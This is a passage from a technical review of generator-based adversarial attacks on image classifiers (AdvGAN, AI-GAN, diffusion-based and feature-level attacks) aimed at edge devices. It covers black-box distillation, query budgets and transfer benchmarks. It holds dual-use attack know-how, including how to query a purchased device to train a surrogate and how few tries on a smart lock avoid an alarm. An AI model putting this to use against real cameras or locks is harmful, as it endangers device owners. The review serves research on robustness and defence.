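The images $x_{\text{PGD}}$ come from the attacker that gives the system its name. In each iteration, it runs 7 steps of PGD to produce untargeted adversarial examples for training the classifying head. This is adversarial training of the discriminator, not the target model. Bai and colleagues expected a more robust discriminator to make the generator produce stronger attacks and to make GAN training more stable.

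The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_f(t\mid x+G(x,t))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_D(t\mid x+G(x,t))\big] - \mathcal{L}_S,$$

where $P_f$ is the target model's probability. (In the experiments, they used Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 0 for the targeted attack.) Suppose the classifying head gives an altered cat image a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck", the target. The discriminator's next update tries to raise ln 0.6, or −0.51, towards zero. The generator's update tries to do the same for ln 0.1, or −2.30.

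AI-GAN's generator has to fool both the fixed target model and a second classifier, in effect built into the discriminator, that keeps learning to resist its attacks. Baluja and Fischer had already found that training a generator against several classifiers at once helped it fool new ones. Unlike their method, AI-GAN needs the correct class of every training image.

The other addition is a pretrained encoder. The first half of the generator, the encoder, compresses an image into a list of numbers $z$. Bai and colleagues trained this half beforehand, without class labels, using a contrastive loss:

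$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

Usually, $i$ and $j$ are two differently cropped or recoloured copies of one picture, $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch, and sim measures how alike two lists are. The loss is 0.37 if a copy scores 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 with two copies of another picture, but 1.77 if it scores 0.2 with its partner and 0.9 and 0.1 with the others. The encoder therefore learns to pick out what stays the same when a picture changes superficially, and the generator doesn't have to learn about photographs while it learns to attack.

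### AI-GAN's success rates, with AdvGAN's figures put right

All the attacks below were targeted and were tested on undefended models that the attacker had white-box access to during training. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last row uses 50 classes picked at random from ImageNet.

| Images | Target model | L∞ bound | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 0.3 | 99.1% |
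| MNIST | Model B | 0.3 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 8/255 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 8/255 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 8/255 | 87.8% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 92.9% |

The averages combine target classes with somewhat different rates. On Wide ResNet-34, the rate ranged from 88.9% for the hardest class to 98.9% for the easiest. Against classifiers hardened by adversarial training, it stayed below 24%.

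Bai and colleagues compare these results with AdvGAN's, but they swap AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 figures in their table. Mangla and colleagues list the figures in the same order as the AdvGAN paper.

| | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN, as Bai and colleagues list it | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| AdvGAN, as Xiao and colleagues reported it | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| AI-GAN | 95.4% | 95.8% |

As printed, the results put AI-GAN 3.9 points below AdvGAN on ResNet-32 and 1.1 points above it on Wide ResNet-34. With the figures in their proper columns, AI-GAN is 0.7 points above AdvGAN on ResNet-32 and 3.5 points below it on Wide ResNet-34. These results don't clearly show a stronger attack, but roughly matching AdvGAN is a good result because a single AI-GAN generator covers all ten classes.

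The CIFAR-100 figures are more impressive, since one generator replaces 100 separate ones. Bai and colleagues' claim that AI-GAN is the first method of its kind to scale to ImageNet needs qualifying, because Baluja and Fischer attacked a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier in 2017, though with a separate generator for each target. Bai and colleagues used only 50 classes, partly because adversarial training on the full dataset takes enormous computing power (they mention 128 GPUs). The PGD attacker meant to strengthen AI-GAN therefore also limits how far it can scale.

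The paper doesn't report what happens without the PGD attacker, the classifying head or the pretrained encoder, so any of the three might account for most of the performance or none of it. Although the title refers to IoT systems (internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors), the experiments tested attacks on standard image classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence about a compressed model on a device.

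### One perturbation for every image

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2018) changed what the generator produces. According to Bai and colleagues, it was the first paper to use generative models for universal perturbations as well as perturbations tailored to each image, with targeted and untargeted versions of both.

A universal perturbation δ has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen, so the attacker uses training to find one pattern that keeps the average loss $\mathbb{E}_x[\ell_f(x+\delta,\,t)]$ low over many images. Once the attacker has the pattern, they no longer need the generator. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, δ has 150,528 values, or about 150 kilobytes at one byte each, and applying it takes one addition per value. A cheap chip that couldn't run a generator with millions of parameters could plausibly do this if spliced into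 a camera's signal path.

A fixed pattern has the weakness that it can't adapt to the image underneath. Baluja and Fischer's nearly universal patterns, for instance, almost never worked when the target class was "volcano". A printed patch is a reusable pattern for the physical world.

### Whole images made from noise

An attacker who can submit any picture doesn't need to start from a real one. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, credit Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) with introducing "unrestricted adversarial examples", which come entirely from a generative model. Song and colleagues took a GAN that someone had already trained to draw images of a requested class, and searched its noise inputs for a $z$ that met the condition

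$$f\big(G(z,y)\big) = t, \qquad t \neq y.$$

Here $G(z,y)$ is supposed to be a picture of class $y$, such as a cat, which the target model $f$ calls a truck.

This stretches the definition of an adversarial example, because there is no original input and so no perturbation to bound. The only remaining requirement is that a person would recognise the picture as class $y$, which only people can check. A blurry image halfway between a cat and a truck would satisfy the equation without showing any fault in the classifier.

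In *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Yu, Song and Lu (2019) trained a generator to produce such images directly for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They first trained an ordinary conditional GAN, in which both networks receive the class as an extra input. They then added a misclassification loss, but returned to ordinary training for one iteration in every few so that the images would keep their class. This worked for classes with similar outlines, such as a pullover that the classifier took for a coat, but not for trousers and sneakers.

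Their second design splits the job. One half of the generator draws a clean picture $x'$ and the other a perturbation $r$, and the final image is

$$x_f = \frac{x' + p\,r}{1+p}, \qquad p = 0.25.$$

Dividing by $1+p$ keeps pixel values in range. A pixel of 240 with a perturbation of 100 would go to 265 if $p\,r$ were only added, but the division reduces it to 212. The images looked better than those from the first design, and the average perturbation was 5% of the full range, or about 13 brightness levels. The classifier misread all the examples shown in the paper, but the paper gives no success rates, so the share of failures is unknown.

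The discriminator is necessary here because, with no original image and no bound, nothing else in the loss stops the generator from drawing an actual sneaker when it should draw trousers.

### A generator that works in small steps

Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, left AdvGAN's losses and discriminator alone and replaced the generator. AdvGAN's generator produces its perturbation in one go, whereas PGD takes many small steps. Xie and colleagues combined the two ideas, with a small network $F$ that chooses the direction of each step:

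$$h_{j+1} = h_j + \frac{T}{N}\,F(h_j,\,t_j), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

This numerically solves a neural ordinary differential equation (NODE), a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. $F$ has six convolutional layers and also receives the time $t_j$. With $T$ = 0.05 and $N$ = 5, the image passes through the same six layers five times, and each pass adds 0.01 times the layers' output to the image.

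The figures below are for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 15/255, almost twice the usual bound. Each attack used VGG-16, a classic image classifier, and the transfer column gives its average success on five other networks. MI-FGSM is a multi-step version of FGSM that carries over momentum from earlier gradients. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures in decibels how close the altered image is to the original, with higher values meaning smaller changes.

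| Attack | Success on VGG-16 | Average success on five other models | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.3% | 45.3% | 24.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 81.9% | 58.2% | 26.6 |
| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 51.0% | 25.7 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 53.7% | 27.3 |
| NODE-AdvGAN-T | 96.5% | 74.4% | 27.2 |

The new generator makes smaller changes than AdvGAN's but barely improves transfer in this test, and MI-FGSM transfers better than either. NODE-AdvGAN-T, which has the same structure but a different training bound, improves transfer much more. Xie and colleagues clipped the generator's output to 10/255 during training and to 15/255 during the attack, so a change of 13 levels is cut to 10 in training but stays at 13 in the attack. They suggest that the tighter limit pushes the generator towards features that many models share.

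They chose 10/255 by looking at transfer to three of the five test networks, which biases the results on those three upward. But the rate on the other two also rose sharply, from 45.6% to 71.2% on ResNet-34 and from 40.6% to 65.9% on DenseNet-121. The trick also worked with AdvGAN's original generator, so it doesn't depend on the differential equation.

The new structure helped more against DenseNet-121, raising untargeted success from 74.7% to 87.1% and targeted success from 85.5% to 96.9%. The multi-step gradient attacks reached only 15% to 22% in the targeted test, which looks too low for white-box attacks on an undefended network. Huang and Tang report 94.4% for targeted PGD on a ResNet-50, though with different images and settings. Weak baselines probably explain part of the gap between NODE-AdvGAN and the gradient attacks.

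### Pretrained image models in place of a discriminator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up a little at a time. Huang and Tang's attack, ScoreAdv, takes a diffusion model that OpenAI had already trained and steers it while it works. Between cleaning steps, it nudges the half-finished image $\bar{x}$ towards the target class:

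$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + s\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_{\bar{x}}\log p_f(t\mid\bar{x}), \qquad s = 0.3,$$

where σ² depends on how much noise the current step involves. The next cleaning step pulls the image back towards something natural, so the diffusion model does the job that a discriminator does during AdvGAN's training. The attacker can also supply a reference photograph, and ScoreAdv blends in the regions that matter most to the classifier. At the end, it adjusts the starting noise and runs the whole process again, for three rounds of 1,000 steps.

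Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, used a different part of an image generator. Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image system, includes an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. Their attack keeps both fixed. It encodes the original image $x$ and then adjusts the code $z$ over 150 steps to lower

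$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\ell\big(f(\tau(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),\,y\big)\big] + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $f$ is a surrogate model, $y$ is the correct class, and τ is a random resizing and cropping, so that the attack still works after a classifier preprocesses the picture. The other term penalises values beyond ε = 16/255, with λ = 10. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs the change to the code. Small changes to a latent code mostly decode into smooth, broad changes in the picture, not fine-grained noise. Shaar and colleagues argue that smooth changes are more likely to fool models of different designs.

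In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a new generator, called JAD, without a discriminator. They ran PGD and MI-FGSM against two very different classifiers, a VGG network and a vision transformer, and trained a diffusion model on the resulting pairs of clean and adversarial images. Extra losses concentrate the changes in regions that both classifiers rely on and preserve the rest of the image. Unlike AdvGAN, which learns from the target model's outputs, JAD learns from finished adversarial examples. During an attack, it also queries the target model and keeps the most effective candidate images.

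### How real the images look

A perturbation bound already keeps an altered image close to its original, so the discriminator can only influence which of the permitted changes the generator makes. Xiao and colleagues' MNIST experiment, in which the discriminator raised the attack success rate, is still the only direct test of its value.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the discriminator does little for realism. They tried weights for the GAN loss from 1 down to 0.0001 and settled on 0.01. The generator's GAN loss can't exceed ½ in their version, so the discriminator adds at most 0.005 to the total, while the misclassification loss can easily be several points. The discriminator can still matter once the misclassification loss reaches zero, but they didn't test this by setting the GAN loss weight to zero.

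AdvGAN's images in the same study support the same conclusion. If an attack changed every value by the full 15 levels, the PSNR would be 24.6. AdvGAN's images for DenseNet-121 averaged 24.8, so the generator was changing nearly every pixel by nearly the maximum, even though it was trained with a discriminator.

Pretrained models don't guarantee realism either. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people single images and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of images from the Latent Transfer Attack, about the same as the 19.2% for GI-FGSM, a gradient attack on pixels. Images from DiffAttack, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model, reached 57.0%, but DiffAttack was much worse at fooling other classifiers. The sample is small, and Shaar and colleagues treat the result as a rough indication.

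Their images also seem to break the stated bound. An image that stays within 16/255 must have a PSNR of at least 24.05, and theirs averaged 22.3, so some of them, and probably most, exceed the bound. This happens because an average overshoot of 4 levels adds a penalty of only about 0.16 to the loss, while the classification loss can gain several points. The attack's success rates therefore aren't comparable with those of attacks that stay within 16/255.

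ScoreAdv does better on automatic measures. With a reference photograph, its images had a PSNR of 30.8, against 23.9 for PGD, and their overall statistics were closer to those of real photographs. Huang and Tang didn't ask people to judge the images, though human judgment matters more for unrestricted examples than for any other kind.

Huang and Tang argue that GANs train unstably, lose variety and produce worse images than diffusion models. This is a fair objection to GANs that generate a whole image from noise, but it applies less to AdvGAN, whose generator only adds a small change to a real photograph. Neither Huang and Tang nor Shaar and colleagues include a GAN-based attack in their comparisons, so they don't test the claim that diffusion models generate better attacks than GANs.

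### How well the images transfer

Attacks that use pretrained models seem to transfer well. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the Latent Transfer Attack fooled eight other networks 88.7% of the time on average. Its biggest advantage was on vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches and often resist attacks made on convolutional networks. With the same surrogate, ScoreAdv averaged 51.2% on nine other models, compared with 23.8% for PGD. The averages for ScoreAdv and the Latent Transfer Attack don't show which is better, because ScoreAdv has to produce a chosen wrong class, while any wrong class counts as a success for the Latent Transfer Attack.

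The most relevant target for edge devices in these tests is MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, which Shaar and colleagues attacked in its ordinary form. The latent attack had no clear advantage against it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the latent attack succeeded 91.4% of the time, while P2FA, an attack that works on pixels and the surrogate's internal features, succeeded 97.8% of the time. With ResNet-152, the success rates were 89.6% and 98.5%. The latent attack did better only with VGG-16, where it succeeded 99.9% of the time against 96.7% for P2FA.

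Huang and Tang also attacked MobileFace, a face-recognition network for phones. Faces that ScoreAdv made with a larger network as surrogate fooled MobileFace in 97.5% of cases on one dataset and 84.0% on another, compared with 24.0% and 30.7% for the best competing attack. ScoreAdv steers the image towards the target person's face, so part of that gap may come from images that really look like that person rather than from a fault in the recogniser.

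### The time each image takes

Generators are still much faster than gradient-based attacks. Xie and colleagues timed 10,000 images on a desktop graphics card. AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds, NODE-AdvGAN 1.08, FGSM 2.60 and MI-FGSM 17.19. Bai and colleagues report under 0.01 seconds per 1,000 images for AI-GAN and 0.7 seconds for 20-step PGD. Neither set of timings includes the generators' training.

Yu and colleagues report very different times on MNIST, with 13 milliseconds per image for their generator and 53 for FGSM. Their generator is over 1,000 times slower than AdvGAN, though its networks are not obviously larger. They may have processed the images one at a time, while the other tests used large batches. If so, their figure is a better estimate of the delay in attacking a live camera.

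The methods without a discriminator need much more work for each image:

| Attack | Trains a discriminator? | Work for each new image | Model needed during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN, AI-GAN | Yes | One pass through the generator | None |
| NODE-AdvGAN | Yes | Five passes through a six-layer network | None |
| AdvGAN++ | Yes | One pass through the target's convolutional layers, one through the generator | Target, for its features |
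| JAD | No | 50 denoising steps and a search | Target, for its answers |
| Latent Transfer Attack | No | 150 rounds, each with one decoding and four passes through the surrogate | Surrogate, for its gradients |
| ScoreAdv | No | Up to 3,000 denoising steps | Target or surrogate, for its gradients |

Huang and Tang don't report how long ScoreAdv takes. To keep up with a camera at 30 frames a second, it would have to finish each denoising step in about 11 microseconds, which is impossible for a large diffusion model. An attacker who prepares a single image in advance can wait, and may prefer the slower methods because of how well their examples transfer to other models. An attacker altering live video needs a faster method such as AdvGAN or AI-GAN, or a stored universal perturbation, which can be applied without running a generator.

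## How can a generator be trained when the target model is hidden?

AdvGAN trains its generator with gradients from the target model, which an attacker can't compute without the model's weights. An attacker who copies the model out of a microcontroller's memory can use this method directly. Others need a surrogate model to supply the gradients. They can query the target and train the surrogate to imitate it, or they can train the generator against ordinary classifiers without querying the target, and rely on the adversarial examples also fooling the target.

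### Static distillation

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of imitating a hidden model $b$. In static distillation, the attacker sends $b$ a collection of ordinary images, records its outputs, and trains a surrogate $f$ to reproduce them:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{H}(f(x),\,b(x))\big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(f(x),b(x)) = -\sum_i b_i(x)\ln f_i(x).$$

Here $b_i$ and $f_i$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class $i$. The cross-entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is smallest when the models agree. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against $f$ as if it were the target. Xiao and colleagues used images from outside the target's training set, since a real attacker might not have the training data.

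A surrogate can closely match $b$ on an original image and still mislead the generator. In an invented example, $b$ gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "truck", while the surrogate gives 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. The cross-entropy is 0.378, barely above the lowest possible value of 0.375, so the surrogate looks like an excellent copy. The generator then finds a perturbation that changes the surrogate's probabilities to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. If $b$'s probabilities hardly change, the attack has failed, but the attacker doesn't know this because they haven't tested the altered image on $b$.

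### Dynamic distillation

Dynamic distillation keeps querying the target while the generator trains. Iteration $i$ has two steps:

1. Keep the surrogate $f_{i-1}$ fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it with AdvGAN's usual loss, starting from their previous weights. This gives the generator $G_i$.
2. Keep $G_i$ fixed, send its altered images to $b$, and update the surrogate so that it matches $b$ on both the original and the altered images:

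$$f_i = \arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{H}(f(x),b(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{H}\big(f(x+G_i(x)),\,b(x+G_i(x))\big)\big].$$

In the cat example, $b$ still gives the altered image 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the cross-entropy for that image is 2.26. Updating the surrogate reduces this error and makes the perturbation less effective against it, so the generator has to produce a different one. A perturbation that also fools $b$ remains effective after the update, because the surrogate has no error to correct.

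Xiao and colleagues tested both methods with targeted attacks on undefended models, using the same bounds as before (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10).

| Images | Hidden model | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | Model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST | Model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

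The two static results on CIFAR-10 are close to the success rate of about 10% that random assignment to the ten classes would give. With dynamic distillation, the attack came within 4 to 7 percentage points of its white-box results on MNIST, and within 16 to 18 points on CIFAR-10.

The gap probably arises mainly because static distillation doesn't train the surrogate on the target's responses to perturbed inputs. The surrogate's design also seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues gave the surrogate the architecture of Model C, and static distillation worked far better on Model C than on the other two MNIST models. A surrogate with the target's architecture may make more of the same mistakes, even on inputs it hasn't trained on. If Xiao and colleagues used a similarly small network to imitate the ResNets, the difference in architecture could explain part of the poor CIFAR-10 results.

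Xiao and colleagues' method still depends partly on transfer, although they say it doesn't, because all the generator's gradients come from the surrogate and the altered images have to work on the target, which is a different model. Querying the target makes the images more likely to work there, because the answers are used to correct the surrogate where the generator is currently attacking it.

### The cost in queries

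Static distillation needs one query for each image the attacker collects. Dynamic distillation also needs new queries for the altered images each time the generator changes. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries they used.

Xie and colleagues trained their generators for 150 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Querying the target about every altered image in every pass would take 7.5 million queries. At the speeds that Huckelberry and colleagues measured on microcontroller boards, this would take roughly three days on the fastest board and three weeks on the slowest. An attacker could save queries by using fewer images or updating the surrogate less often, but nobody has measured how much this would reduce the success rate.

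These queries are practical for someone who owns the device. Once trained, the generator works without further queries, so the attacker could use it on other units that run the same model.

### When the device returns only a label, or yes or no

When a device reveals only the class it chose, the attacker can still train a surrogate by treating that class as having a probability of 1. If the device returns "cat" and the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of 0.10, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.10, or 2.30, which corrects the surrogate about as strongly as before.

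An attacker who sees only labels loses information about near misses. A perturbation that lowers the target's probability for "cat" from 0.90 to 0.51 has almost worked, but the label stays the same, so the surrogate would be trained as if the perturbation had no effect. Label-only distillation should therefore need more queries to produce an equally good surrogate, though Xiao and colleagues don't test this.

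Some devices reveal even less, such as a smart lock that either opens or stays shut. If the lock's model only separates two classes, such as "owner" and "anyone else", this is equivalent to a label. If the model has many classes, a failed attempt shows only that the image didn't produce the required class. That is very little information for training a surrogate, but it is enough to choose among perturbations prepared in advance on other models.

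### Training without any queries

In a transfer attack, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines it, the attacker makes the adversarial examples without querying the target. The attacker therefore gets no warning if the surrogate is a poor stand-in. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that these attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on the hidden model. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici's finding that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example will transfer to an unseen model.

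An attack's success can depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. In Xie and colleagues' untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, AdvGAN trained against VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 92.6% of the time but DenseNet-121 only 34.7%. When they trained it against ResNet-34, it fooled DenseNet-121 83.9% of the time. An attacker can't tell which surrogate is better without querying the target.

Published tests also tend to make the attack easier than it might be in practice. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) notes that most of them assume the attacker knows the target's training dataset and list of classes. That assumption is plausible for a camera that uses a downloaded ImageNet model, but less so for one whose model was trained on a manufacturer's private recordings.

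### Generators that disturb shared features

Adversarial examples from generators may transfer better to a hidden model than those from gradient attacks. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attribute generators' good transfer to training on a whole distribution of images, whereas a gradient attack fits its perturbation to a single image. A generator can still fit its surrogate too closely, as AdvGAN did with VGG-16.

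One remedy is to change the loss. AdvGAN's misclassification loss uses the surrogate's final class scores, which depend on how that model combines its features. Other models may share many of these features, such as edges and textures, but combine them differently. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) looked for similarities between pretrained networks and trained its generator to target the surrogate's first layer, on the hypothesis that this would improve transfer.

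Later generators mostly attack a middle layer. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, describe two of them, LTP and BIA. If $f_l(x)$ stands for the surrogate's features at layer $l$ and $x_a$ for the altered image, the generators minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LTP}} = -\big\|f_l(x)-f_l(x_a)\big\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BIA}} = \frac{f_l(x)\cdot f_l(x_a)}{\|f_l(x)\|\,\|f_l(x_a)\|}.$$

LTP increases the distance between the two sets of features, while BIA makes them point in different directions. Suppose an image has the features (2, 0, 1). Doubling them to (4, 0, 2) gives a squared distance of 5, so LTP's loss falls from 0 to −5, but BIA's loss stays at 1 because the direction is the same. Changing the original features to (0, 3, 1) instead lowers both losses, to −13 for LTP and 0.14 for BIA. Neither loss uses class labels or a discriminator. A fixed bound keeps the perturbation small.

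Nakka and Alahi found a weakness in LTP when they examined a layer of VGG-16. The layer has 512 channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. LTP's generator strongly disturbed one channel, moderately disturbed a few others, and left about 83% of the channels largely unaffected. The most disturbed channels all responded to circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image. The attack therefore depends on the target model also being sensitive to that pattern.

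Nakka and Alahi's method, NAT, trains a separate generator for each channel. They first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of ImageNet, which took 15 minutes each and 128 hours in total. They then ranked the generators by how well their images fooled DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 on the full dataset. An attacker without a spare model can rank the generators on VGG-16 itself, and Nakka and Alahi say this still beats the earlier methods.

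They tested the attack on 41 ImageNet models with a perturbation bound of 10/255, counting any change in the predicted class as a success. On 16 convolutional networks, the best single generator averaged an 84.0% success rate, compared with 71.5% for LTP and 64.8% for BIA. On seven vision transformers, it averaged 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for BIA, the best of the earlier methods. Disturbing a convolutional network's features evidently has much less effect on a model with a very different design.

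### Several tries with a yes-or-no answer

Having 40 generators also helps an attacker who learns only whether an attempt worked. Nakka and Alahi passed each image through several generators and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled the target.

| Target models | 1 try | 10 tries | 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 vision transformers | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

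Extra tries help less than they would if the tries were independent and equally good. Ten independent tries with a 25% success rate each would succeed at least once in 94% of cases. The later generators may be weaker, or most of the generators may fail on the same images. The earlier methods had only one try, so the fair comparison is with the one-try column.

Ten queries are far fewer than distillation requires, and an attacker can easily make them on a purchased device. On someone else's smart lock, each query would be a real attempt to get in, and ten failures might trigger an alarm.

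### Several surrogates at once

Another way to avoid fitting one surrogate too closely is to train against several. *NAG* (2017) summed the losses from seven networks to train one generator, which fooled them about 80% of the time on average. The best generator trained on a single network averaged 72.6% across the same seven. But all seven networks were used in training, so the 80%, unlike Baluja and Fischer's results on unseen classifiers, doesn't show how well the attack would work on a hidden model.

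A newer benchmark gives clearer evidence from gradient attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them on the same 1,000 images with a bound of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM, the multi-step attack with momentum, fooled four vision transformers 22.8% of the time on average. A basic attack that used four convolutional networks together as surrogates, and none of the transformers, raised this to 54.4%.

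For targeted attacks, *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator, TTP, to make altered images resemble the target class in a surrogate's feature space. Another generator, M3D, trains against two surrogates and tries to reduce the disagreement between them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MobileNetV2 assigned images to the attacker's class 79.8% of the time with M3D, compared with 52.4% with TTP. The second surrogate may explain M3D's better result, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

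### Generators and gradient attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks include LTP and GE-AdvGAN. GE-AdvGAN is a descendant of AdvGAN that modifies the gradients used to update the generator. CDTP is an earlier generator whose loss compares the surrogate's outputs for the clean and altered images. MEF and OPS are recent gradient attacks. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly, and OPS computes gradients while randomly varying the image and the surrogate.

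| Attack | Type | MobileNetV2 | Average of four vision transformers | Average of all 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 90.3% | 23.8% | 52.2% |
| CDTP | Generator | 98.4% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 98.4% | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| MI-FGSM | Gradient | 53.4% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| MEF | Gradient | 94.1% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS | Gradient | 98.6% | 94.8% | 91.2% |

The best generator far outperforms MI-FGSM and roughly matches MEF, but OPS clearly beats it on transformers and on the overall average. The generators are still faster, since many of the stronger gradient attacks compute gradients for several varied copies of the image at every step.

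The generators did especially well against MobileNetV2, the only target here designed for phones. LTP and CDTP fooled it almost every time. However, Wang and colleagues tested the standard model on a desktop system, and a quantised copy may respond differently. They also allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual bound.

The attacks used the same images and bound, but other conditions were less equal. Wang and colleagues made the gradient attacks on ResNet-50 but don't name the surrogates in their table of generator results. GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 90.1% of the time and ResNet-50 only 68.1%, which would be odd if it had trained against ResNet-50. The average of 13 targets also includes five defended models and ResNet-50 itself, to which the gradient attacks had white-box access. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different types of attack may mislead, partly because attackers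 can combine the types.

### Why older comparisons were often unequal

Many papers compared a new attack with weak older ones. Wang and colleagues found that VMI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM, transferred better than several gradient attacks published after it. Xie and colleagues compared their generators only with FGSM and three of its early multi-step versions. In the 2026 benchmark, the strongest of those three, NI-FGSM, averaged 40.0%, about half of MEF's 77.5%. The results from Xie and colleagues therefore don't show that a generator transfers better than a modern gradient attack.

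Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* how much the choice of baseline can matter. They limited perturbations to 8/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the target models still correctly classified 87.8% of the images altered by I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. Adding momentum and several kinds of random change to the image reduced the models' accuracy to 42.4%, averaged over ten surrogates. A generator that looks impressive compared with I-FGSM could therefore look mediocre compared with the stronger attack.

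AdvGAN's comparison on hidden models has a different problem, because the attacks had unequal access to the target. Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against FGSM and an optimisation attack on targets hardened by adversarial training. AdvGAN could query the target to train a distilled copy of it, whereas the other two relied on transfer from another model. Even with this advantage, AdvGAN succeeded only 12% to 24% of the time on CIFAR-10, which was 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points more often than FGSM.

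Details of the test can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues found that many earlier studies skipped the resizing and cropping that a deployed model normally applies. Restoring these steps raised the targets' accuracy under I-FGSM slightly, from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues add that some researchers never saved their adversarial examples as ordinary image files, so they never checked whether the perturbations would survive rounding to whole brightness levels. An attacker who feeds 8-bit images into a camera's signal path can't avoid that rounding.

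## Do quantisation and pruning stop attacks made on larger models?

Quantisation rounds numbers inside the network, which might spoil an adversarial example made on the full-precision original. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (Eslami Abyane and Hemmati, 2021) describes quantisation as a simple defence that needs few resources, but the evidence supports this only for some attacks. Attacks that minimise the change to the input often fail on an 8-bit copy, while those that use the whole perturbation bound usually still work.

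### How rounding erases or enlarges a perturbation

Suppose a layer stores its values in steps of 0.05. If a perturbation moves a value from 0.50 to 0.52, both numbers round to 10 steps and the change disappears. If it moves a value from 0.51 to 0.53, the stored value rises from 10 steps to 11. The next layer then receives 0.55 instead of 0.50, so the change has grown from 0.02 to 0.05. Researchers call this effect quantisation shift.

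On average, rounding leaves the size of a small change the same. If the rounding points are 0.05 apart and the original values lie evenly between them, adding 0.02 moves 40% of the rounded values up by 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, for an average increase of 0.02. Take a unit that adds up 576 values (a 3 × 3 patch across 64 channels), each with a weight of 1. Without rounding, raising every value by 0.02 adds 11.5 to the sum. With rounding, it still adds 11.5 on average, typically give or take 0.6.

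This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the values are independent. But it suggests that rounding does little against a perturbation that lines up with the weights across many values. The rounding error is likely to restore the correct classification only if the adversarial example has barely crossed the boundary between two classes.

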